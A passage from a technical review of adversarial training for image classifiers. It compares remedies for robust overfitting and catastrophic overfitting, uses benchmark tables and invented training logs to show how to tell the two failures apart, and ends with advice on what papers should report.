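Resetting to the average does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average also drifts. The best checkpoint had 38.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as without resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the method reset 68 times in 100 epochs.

### Stopping before test robustness declines

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and avoided nearly all of the decline in robust accuracy.

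They then compared it with methods that reduce overfitting in ordinary training. These include cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The last row shows the result of adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The table gives robust test error in percent, with each method at its best setting. The final error is averaged over five epochs, except in the early-stopping row, which gives the error of the chosen checkpoint.

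| Method | Best | Final | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| Weight decay (ℓ2 penalty) | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that no other method did better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Weaker settings of these methods left robust overfitting in place, while stronger ones prevented the network from learning enough. Only extra images combined with early stopping improved on early stopping alone. With extra images, robust error still rose by the end of training, but most of the increase came from large fluctuations between epochs (a standard deviation of 4.3 points), not from a steady decline in robustness.

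Early stopping selects the best checkpoint but cannot improve it. Later methods have done better by raising peak robust accuracy and reducing the decline that follows.

### Smoothing the weights

Weight averaging is one such method. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack from 44.3 to 50.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and added only 1 percent to the training time. The gain was 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

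Both versions used the best checkpoint on held-out images, so averaging must do more than avoid a decline late in training. However, the CIFAR-10 gain may be unusually large, because PGD training reached 47.5 percent at its best checkpoint in the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, about three points more than in this benchmark. Pan and Yao also say they applied averaging to every method, which conflicts with their separate results for PGD with and without it.

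A weight average over about five epochs is too short to retain weights from long before the decline. It probably helps by cancelling fluctuations between batches and settling in a flatter part of the loss surface. If all the recent weights have overfitted, their average probably has too. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) starts from the related hypothesis that weight averaging works better once another method has reduced robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.

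In the same comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which is designed to find flatter regions directly, raised peak robust accuracy and nearly removed the later decline. Perturbing the weights takes one more gradient computation per step. That raises the total from 11 to 12 with PGD-10, an increase of about 9%, but would raise it from two to three with FGSM, an increase of 50%.

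### More varied images

Augmentation makes it harder for a network to memorize individual images. The cutout and mixup results show that it can considerably reduce the decline without improving much on the best checkpoint. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* still listed augmentation among the main remedies in 2025, alongside methods for finding flat minima.

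Generated images have had a larger effect, nearly removing the decline on CIFAR-10 and also raising the best accuracy. Recent records depend on very large collections, such as the 50 million images Wu and colleagues used to train vision transformers in 2025.

Pan and Yao object that very large sets of generated images blur the boundary between training and test data, which could inflate robustness scores. They cite a 2025 paper by Pan, Tang and colleagues, *Rethinking RobustBench*, on the similarity between generated and test images. Their own benchmark bans all additional images.

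Wang, Pang and colleagues used a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, but the test images come from the same source, so some generated images may closely resemble them. A classifier trained on those images could do better on the CIFAR-10 test set than on similar photographs from elsewhere. Researchers could measure this bias by retraining without the generated images closest to the test set.

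The objection counts more against the record scores than against the evidence that extra images reduce robust overfitting. Pan and Yao worry about collections of hundreds of millions of images, whereas the decline nearly vanished with 500,000. The improvement with more data also agrees with the theory that robust learning needs more examples.

### Robustness and cost without extra data

Pan and Yao's benchmark gives the most direct comparison of current one-step methods. Every method uses the same network on each dataset, the same 100-epoch schedule and only the original training images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds, and training time in seconds. LIET, a one-step method from 2025, removes label information during training. Removing it makes sense if FGSM perturbations help a network by revealing the label.

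| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1 | 1,902 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 1,941 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 5,612 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 35,944 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 2,605 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 11,463 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 6,954 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 | 7,027 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 28,573 |

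All the one-step methods in this table do about as well as ordinary PGD training or better, but they also use weight averaging, so averaged PGD is the fairer comparison. LIET comes within half a point of averaged PGD on all three datasets and takes about 40 percent as long. N-FGSM is two to three points behind on the CIFAR datasets but takes even less time. One-step training without extra data can therefore come close to PGD at this radius.

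Pan's method slightly exceeded LIET under the same protocol, with 50.5 percent on CIFAR-10, 27.2 on CIFAR-100 and 20.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. In the main results, no CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet run triggered a reset, so those scores reflect the training method alone. However, a method that prevents collapse on one dataset may need new settings on another. With one of Pan's penalties at its CIFAR-10 strength, accuracy was only 11.2 percent on CIFAR-100 and 7.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

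### Robust-overfitting remedies against collapse

Early stopping can save a collapsing run, but it gives up much more robustness than it does in PGD training. With early stopping, Wong and colleagues got 38.9 percent robust accuracy from plain FGSM, seven points below their best one-step run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 36.4 percent the same way over five seeds, and shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised this to 45.4 percent. At a radius of 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.2 percent, while PGD-10 training reached 30.7 percent.

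Robust overfitting begins after the network's accuracy has peaked, so stopping at the peak loses almost no accuracy. Catastrophic overfitting can happen while the network is still improving, so stopping just before the collapse can forgo further gains. In the 25 runs by Li, Jana and colleagues, those that collapsed before the learning-rate cut at epoch 50 had a lower best accuracy than a full 30-epoch run with a rising and falling learning rate. Runs that had not collapsed by the cut did better than that 30-epoch run.

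Weight averaging often delays the effects of a collapse without preventing it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that random-start FGSM with averaged weights gained little robustness and still collapsed. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also found no benefit from adding ordinary averaging to random-start FGSM. Both papers attribute this to the average eventually filling with weights from after the collapse. With a decay of 0.9995, these weights make up 17 percent of the average one epoch after the collapse and 99 percent after 24 epochs.

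In the benchmark runs Pan analysed, the averaged model survived most collapses on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights did. Jia and colleagues address this by averaging only robust weights. This improved robustness but, like Pan's reset, it requires a way to recognize those weights.

The results for augmentation seem to conflict. Jia and colleagues found that several sophisticated augmentations made fast adversarial training more robust, and chose cutout for their own method. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, RandAugment alone left random-start FGSM with no robustness. One possible reason is that the random-start FGSM model used by Jia and colleagues had not collapsed even without the stronger augmentations, when it had 42.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Augmentation may therefore improve runs that don't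 collapse but do little to prevent collapse.

Weight decay is not enough to prevent collapse either. Pan's plain FGSM runs used a standard value of 0.0005, and all three seeds collapsed. Weight decay may still make collapse less likely, since He et al. found that collapses were more reproducible without it. A penalty on only the outlier weights prevented collapse in the three runs by Zhao et al., which suggests that which weights are penalized matters more than keeping weights small in general.

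There is less evidence on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). De Palma and colleagues mention that a 2024 method with adaptive weight perturbations improves one-step training at large radii. This suggests that the idea can transfer in a modified form, but not that ordinary AWP prevents collapse.

### Collapse remedies against robust overfitting

Replacing FGSM with PGD usually prevents catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 but does little for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found similar declines in robust test accuracy late in training with one-step and ten-step ℓ2 attacks.

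Other ways of strengthening the attack look more promising. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the decline by training at a larger radius after the learning-rate cut. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* changes the goal of the attack. PGD normally maximizes the training loss, which is only a substitute for the classification error. For each wrong class, the alternative, called BETA, maximizes the margin by which that class's score exceeds the correct class's. The attacker and the trainer therefore optimize different quantities. The study reports that this eliminates robust overfitting, but elsewhere says more cautiously that it reduces it. Because the goal is different, BETA's success does not show that a stronger version of ordinary PGD would work.

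Penalties on nonlinearity probably help less. De Palma and colleagues note that multi-step attacks already produce networks that are more locally linear than one-step training does, so GradAlign would have less to correct. In experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, GAT, which also smooths the loss surface, avoided collapse but not a late decline, because keeping a one-step attack effective does not stop the network from overfitting to its training images.

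Repairing a collapse also doesn't prevent robust overfitting. Li, Jana and colleagues ran repaired FGSM training and then switched to PGD, but robust accuracy on held-out images still declined later in the run. They reduced the decline by using a radius of 4/255 in the FGSM stage and chose the final model by early stopping.

Pan's reset is also poorly suited to a slow decline. In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose by only 8.2 points over almost 100 epochs, so a threshold of eight points would trigger a reset near the end of training, if at all. By then, the average would contain mostly weights from the last few epochs, which had already overfitted. A lower threshold would trigger the reset sooner, but ordinary fluctuations could then trigger it too.

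The table brings together the effect of each remedy on both failures. "Unclear" marks combinations without a direct test.

| Remedy | Effect on catastrophic overfitting | Effect on robust overfitting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Usually prevents it at 8/255, but fails at larger radii | Unclear | Pan and Yao; De Palma and colleagues |
| GradAlign | Prevents it even at large radii, at a high cost | Unclear; the related method GAT still declined | Andriushchenko and Flammarion; Li, Wu and colleagues |
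| PGD after a collapse | Restores robustness within a few batches | A late decline remains | Li, Jana and colleagues |
| Reset to averaged weights | Rescued one run of Pan's method; fails for plain FGSM | Unclear, but unlikely to help | Pan |
| Early stopping | Saves only the robustness gained before the collapse | Avoids nearly all of the decline | Wong and colleagues; Rice and colleagues |
| Weight averaging | Often delays it; does not reliably prevent it | Partly reduces it and raises the peak | Jia and colleagues; Pan; Pan and Yao |
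| Adversarial weight perturbation | Unclear; a modified form may help | Nearly removes the decline | De Palma and colleagues; Wang, Li and colleagues |
| Augmentation | Does not reliably prevent it | Reduces the decline | Lin and colleagues; Rice and colleagues |
| Weight decay | Does not prevent it at the standard strength | Does not prevent it without also limiting learning | Pan; Rice and colleagues |
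| Extra or generated images | Unclear | Nearly remove the decline when there are enough of them | Wang, Pang and colleagues |
| More attack steps | Usually prevent it at 8/255 | Little effect | Rice and colleagues |

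## Identifying the failure in a training log or a paper

Most remedies work on only one of the two failures, so anyone whose model has lost robustness needs to know which failure occurred. Four robust accuracies per epoch are usually enough to tell: accuracy under the training attack and under a stronger attack, each measured on training images and on held-out images.

### What to measure each epoch

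1. Before training, set aside some images for validation. Pan and Yao use 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Choose another 1,000 from the images that stay in the training set, and keep both subsets fixed.
2. At the end of each epoch, run both attacks on both subsets, without augmentation and from the same random starting points every time.
3. Record clean accuracy too, and save a copy of the weights.
4. Leave the test images until training is over.

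PGD-10 is a suitable stronger attack for FGSM training, but PGD-10 training requires an even stronger one, such as an attack with 50 steps and random restarts. The four accuracies give both the attack gap and the robust generalization gap.

Running the test attacks on 2,000 images after every epoch adds about 22 percent to the gradient computations needed for training. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes 98,000 gradient computations, and running FGSM and PGD-10 on the 2,000 images takes 22,000. An epoch of PGD-10 training takes 539,000, and the test attacks take 120,000 if the stronger one is a single 50-step run. Testing every fifth epoch would reduce the added computation to about 4 percent, but a collapse could then go unnoticed for several epochs.

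With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 1.6 points. Estimates of the change between epochs are more precise because the images stay the same. If the model gets 60 images wrong that it previously classified correctly, and gets 30 right that it previously misclassified, accuracy falls by 3 points with a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

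Two technical mistakes can spoil the log. Attacks run for the log will change the training run if they share its random number generator, so they need a separate one. Averaged weights also need their own batch-normalization statistics, which the network uses to rescale its internal values. Pan found that an averaged model with outdated statistics scored no better than guessing, and recomputed them on 4,096 training images before each analysis. Outdated statistics can look like a collapse, but they ruin clean accuracy as well.

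Clean accuracy alone is an unreliable sign of collapse. It rose during the collapse that Pan tracked, but Li, Wu and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply on clean training images and jump on perturbed ones at the moment of collapse.

The three logs below are invented, and their entries are accuracies in percent.

### A log with a collapse

This run uses plain FGSM training.

| Epoch | Training, FGSM | Training, PGD-10 | Validation, FGSM | Validation, PGD-10 |
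|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56 | 49 | 52 | 45 |
| 19 | 57 | 50 | 53 | 46 |
| 20 | 88 | 3 | 79 | 2 |
| 21 | 93 | 0 | 82 | 0 |

The model catastrophically overfits between epochs 19 and 20. PGD accuracy on the training images falls almost to zero while FGSM accuracy jumps. The attack gap grows from 7 to 85 points, and the generalization gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.

The next step is to stop the run and restore the weights from epoch 19. Resuming with the same settings would probably lead to another collapse, so the training attack should change too, for example to N-FGSM. Another option is to repair the collapsed weights with a few batches of PGD training.

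A repaired model might resist PGD but not other attacks, so it needs testing with several. Besides PGD-10 and FAB, Li, Jana and colleagues used the C&W attack, which is designed to make a wrong class outscore the correct one. The C&W attack revealed no hidden weakness.

### A log with robust overfitting

This run uses PGD-10 training, with a learning-rate cut at epoch 100. The stronger attack is PGD-50 with restarts.

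| Epoch | Training, PGD-10 | Training, PGD-50 | Validation, PGD-10 | Validation, PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 56 | 55 | 49 | 48 |
| 102 | 64 | 63 | 54 | 53 |
| 150 | 80 | 79 | 49 | 48 |
| 200 | 90 | 89 | 45 | 44 |

The attack gap stays at 1 point throughout, so the training attack still works. The model robustly overfits after epoch 102, as accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the validation images under both attacks.

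The wider generalization gap at epoch 102 is not yet a sign of overfitting, because validation accuracy was still rising.

The next step is to keep the weights from epoch 102 and test them once on the test images with AutoAttack. A new run could add weight averaging, adversarial weight perturbation or generated images. Training with more PGD steps would probably not help, since the stronger attack succeeds on almost no training images where PGD-10 fails.

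### A log with both failures

This run uses random-start FGSM for longer than usual.

| Epoch | Training, FGSM | Training, PGD-10 | Validation, FGSM | Validation, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 51 | 46 |
| 100 | 68 | 62 | 54 | 48 |
| 180 | 84 | 75 | 52 | 41 |
| 181 | 97 | 2 | 80 | 1 |

From epoch 100 to epoch 180, PGD accuracy rises by 13 points on the training images and falls by 7 on the validation images, which widens the generalization gap by 20 points. The attack gap grows by only 3 points over the same period, so most of the drop in robust accuracy comes from robust overfitting. The model collapses at epoch 181.

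Returning to epoch 180 would undo the collapse but keep the earlier decline, so epoch 100 is the better choice. A new run needs either a remedy for each failure, such as N-FGSM with early stopping, or a method that addresses both, such as Subspace Adversarial Training.

The generalization gap falls from 34 points to 1 at the collapse. Someone who recorded only this gap might conclude that the overfitting had gone away.

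### Numerical rules for a collapse

Pan gives a rule for finding collapses in the logs of finished runs. All three conditions must hold:

- Validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- It stays below 10 percent for the next three epochs.
- Validation accuracy under FGSM remains above 30 percent.

The FGSM condition excludes runs in which training has broken down and the model fails on everything. In the invented FGSM log, PGD-10 accuracy drops by 44 points at epoch 20, but the rule cannot confirm the collapse until epoch 23. This delay makes the rule better suited to counting collapses afterwards than to stopping one.

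Wong and colleagues designed their five-step PGD check to run during training. A sudden drop in PGD accuracy indicates a collapse. Checking one batch of 128 training images takes 640 gradient computations, less than 1 percent of the number in an FGSM epoch.

Pan's rule can miss a slow collapse, such as the one Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw with DeepFool, because PGD-10 accuracy may never drop 30 points in a single epoch. The rule also excludes a model that recovers within three epochs.

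A fixed drop of 30 points is also too strict for harder datasets. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, no method averages more than 26.8 percent under PGD-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, so even a complete loss of robustness would not count. On CIFAR-100, the best average is 32.6 percent, yet the benchmark reports nine collapsing runs, which suggests a different threshold for that dataset. A relative rule, such as the loss of two thirds of the best accuracy so far, would be easier to apply across datasets.

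The check by Wong and colleagues has different weaknesses. At 45 percent accuracy on 128 images, the standard error is 4.4 points, or 6.2 for the difference between two separate batches. The check is therefore precise enough to detect a fall to zero but not a drop of eight points, the threshold for Pan's reset. Five steps may also be too few once gradient masking sets in, as the misleading three-step result showed. The check uses only training images, so it cannot detect robust overfitting, which raises accuracy on those images.

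An alarm during training can be sensitive because false alarms do little harm. When Pan lowered the reset threshold from eight points to three, three CIFAR-10 runs reset unnecessarily two, five and three times, but still finished with 49.9 to 50.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 12 points, one of two runs collapsed and ended at 7.8 percent.

The threshold for the difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy should also be high, because Pan saw differences of 15 points in healthy runs. A sudden jump is therefore more informative than the size of the difference.

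### Collapses that PGD-10 does not reveal

Both rules rely on PGD accuracy falling when the model collapses. Pan found two collapsed models whose PGD accuracy stayed high on the validation images.

One collapsed run had 43.2 percent accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but only 7.5 percent under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under FGSM was 74.0 percent, about 31 points higher than under PGD-10 and twice the difference in healthy runs. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD perturbations was only 0.055, so measuring it would also have revealed the collapse.

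The other model kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2 percent and a healthy cosine of 0.85 until the end of training. On the test images, its accuracy was 25.6 percent under PGD-50 and 7.6 percent under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the model had memorized the validation images and that no measurement on them could have revealed the failure.

That explanation is doubtful, because the model did not train on the validation images. The comparison also changes both the images and the attack. Gradient masking, which Pan blames for the same result elsewhere in the paper, could make PGD-10 fail on both sets of images. Running PGD-50 and AutoAttack on the validation images would show whether it did.

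Clean test accuracy could have raised suspicion in this case, since it was 92.6 percent, compared with 79 to 81 percent for the models that had not collapsed. An unexplained rise of this size is a good reason to run AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images.

Another check is to compare which images different models still classify correctly under attack. Pan ran AutoAttack on 500 validation images and found that mostly the same images were hard for healthy models, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82. The correlation was only 0.39 for a collapsed model.

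### Wording that blurs the two failures

In a paper, the word "overfitting" is ambiguous unless the text also specifies the attack and the images. *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, states that adversarial training "suffers significantly from overfitting". That sentence alone could describe either failure, but the heading and a citation to Rice and colleagues show that it means robust overfitting.

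The abstract of *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) describes "extreme overfitting during training". The paper's learning curves show robust overfitting, though the phrase sounds like a collapse. PGD accuracy keeps rising on the training images, while on the test images it peaks early and then declines.

Jeddi and colleagues also imprecisely credit Schmidt and colleagues with discovering this problem. Schmidt and colleagues measured a large robust generalization gap, not a decline in robust test accuracy. The better source for the decline is *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice and colleagues.

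Wong, Rice and Kolter wrote the source papers for both failures in early 2020, with their names in a different order on each, so the two papers are easy to confuse. *Fast is Better than Free* is the source for catastrophic overfitting.

A description that mentions only test images can also mislead. Li, Wu and colleagues describe the result of catastrophic overfitting as "significant degeneration on robust generalization". Robust test accuracy does collapse, but so does robust accuracy on the training images, so the generalization gap almost vanishes. They do distinguish this failure from robust overfitting, since they compare the two and look for a common cause.

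### A smaller gap is not less robust overfitting

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, use the generalization gap as a measure of robust overfitting, writing that "a smaller gap indicates better robust generalization and reduced robust overfitting". Their method, HICAT, is meant to stop a network from relying on misleading backgrounds.

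On CIFAR-10, HICAT had a gap of 2.86 points under PGD-10, compared with 3.51 for DHAT, Luo and colleagues' earlier method. They take the smaller gap as confirmation that part of HICAT reduces robust overfitting. HICAT was also more robust on the test images, with 54.6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack against 53.1 percent for DHAT. But the gap at one checkpoint doesn't measure how much robustness either model had lost since its peak.

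A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more robust model. On CIFAR-100, the methods MART and SGLR had gaps of 10.0 and 15.7 points, but SGLR was more accurate on the test images under both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. Among four networks trained with HICAT on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 had the smallest gap, 1.21 points, and the lowest AutoAttack accuracy, 47.0 percent.

A short schedule can also hide robust overfitting. Luo and colleagues trained their CIFAR models for 100 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 80. This left 20 epochs for robust accuracy to decline, compared with 100 in the main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues. A direct test would compare each method's best and final robust accuracy on a longer schedule.

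### Robustness on unseen classes

*Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "robust generalization overfitting" for a different problem. The paper is about vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes, so they can handle classes absent from their training images.

Researchers can make the model robust with little compute by leaving its main network unchanged and training only a short set of numbers that replaces part of each description. Chen and colleagues did this on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, with PGD perturbations of up to 4/255. As training continued, the robust loss fell or stayed stable on training and test images from the classes used in training, but it rose on new classes.

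A small artificial example with two features illustrates the problem. One feature identifies the object in both old and new classes. The other separates the old classes more clearly but has the opposite meaning in the new ones. Ordinary adversarial training relied on the second feature, so the model was robust on the old classes but had no robust accuracy on the new ones.

Chen and colleagues distinguish the problem they study from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines on new images from the training classes. Measuring their problem requires an additional validation subset of images from classes left out of training.

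### What the best checkpoint hides

If a paper reports only its best checkpoint, readers cannot tell a stable method from one that later loses much of its robustness. In the main CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, for example, this would have hidden a later loss of about eight points. Reporting only the final checkpoint is also a problem, because it hides how robust the model once was. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final checkpoint is worse still, as the case of TRADES showed.

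The best checkpoint can also hide a collapse, because it often comes from before the failure. But choosing it by PGD accuracy does not guarantee a robust model. In two of Pan's runs without resets, it selected collapsed models with about 25 percent accuracy under PGD-50 and 7.5 percent under AutoAttack. PGD-10 had overestimated their robustness, so they scored higher than the healthy models from earlier in the same runs.

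### What an average over seeds hides

Pan and Yao report an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46 ± 25.27 percent for ELLE on CIFAR-10, over three seeds. They interpret the large spread as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. Their table omits the individual scores, but readers can infer a good deal about them from the mean and standard deviation.

Suppose two seeds scored a and the third scored b. The mean and the sample standard deviation are then

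mean = (2a + b)/3 and standard deviation = |a − b|/√3

A standard deviation of 25.27 means a and b differ by 43.8 points. With a mean of 32.46, this gives the split mentioned earlier, with two seeds at about 47 percent and one at about 3. Two seeds at 18 percent and one at 62 would also fit, but this is unlikely because no method in the table averages above 50.5 percent.

If neither of the two better seeds exceeded 50.5 percent, the lowest score must lie between 3.3 and 3.6 percent, even if those two scored differently.

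The same calculation for the other attacks suggests what went wrong. CR is another strong attack in the benchmark. The last two columns are inferred, assuming the same seed failed each time. All entries are percentages.

| Attack | Reported for ELLE | Two seeds, inferred | Third seed, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
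| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.1 | 3.3 |

The two seeds inferred to be healthy have the same accuracy under CR and AutoAttack. This fits the rest of the CIFAR-10 table, where the two attacks differ by less than 0.2 points for every other method. The third seed becomes less accurate as the attack gets stronger, a typical sign of gradient masking. It would have looked almost healthy under PGD-10, the attack that Pan and Yao used to select checkpoints.

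This is still an inference. Pan and Yao have released their code and experimental results, and the scores for individual seeds could confirm it. Pan's runs without resets show that such a split can occur, since none of the four models scored close to their mean of 29.1 percent.

A smaller spread can also conceal a failed seed. Random-start FGSM scored 43.09 ± 5.33 percent under AutoAttack, which would fit two seeds at 46 percent and one at 37, close to plain FGSM's average of 37.3 percent in the same table. One possible explanation is that a seed collapsed early and the checkpoint selected was from before the collapse.

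These calculations depend on the number of seeds. Pan lists 8.74 ± 11.65 percent for N-AAER, a variant of N-FGSM, on Tiny-ImageNet. With three seeds, one must have scored at least 21.9 percent, more than the average of any method in the table. With two seeds, the scores would be 17.0 and 0.5 percent, which is more plausible.

### What a paper should report

A reader can identify either failure from a paper that gives:

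- the radius, step size, number of steps and starting point of the training attack
- robust accuracy at the best and final checkpoints, under the same attack, and how the researchers chose the best one
- robust accuracy on the training images at both checkpoints, under the training attack and a stronger one
- AutoAttack accuracy for each seed, including any that collapsed
- whether each score comes from the current weights or their average

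Most papers also include too few runs to support a claim that a method prevents catastrophic overfitting. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in ten collapses, researchers would need 29 runs without a collapse. Those runs would take about 15 hours of GPU time on CIFAR-10 at the speed of random-start FGSM in Pan and Yao's benchmark.
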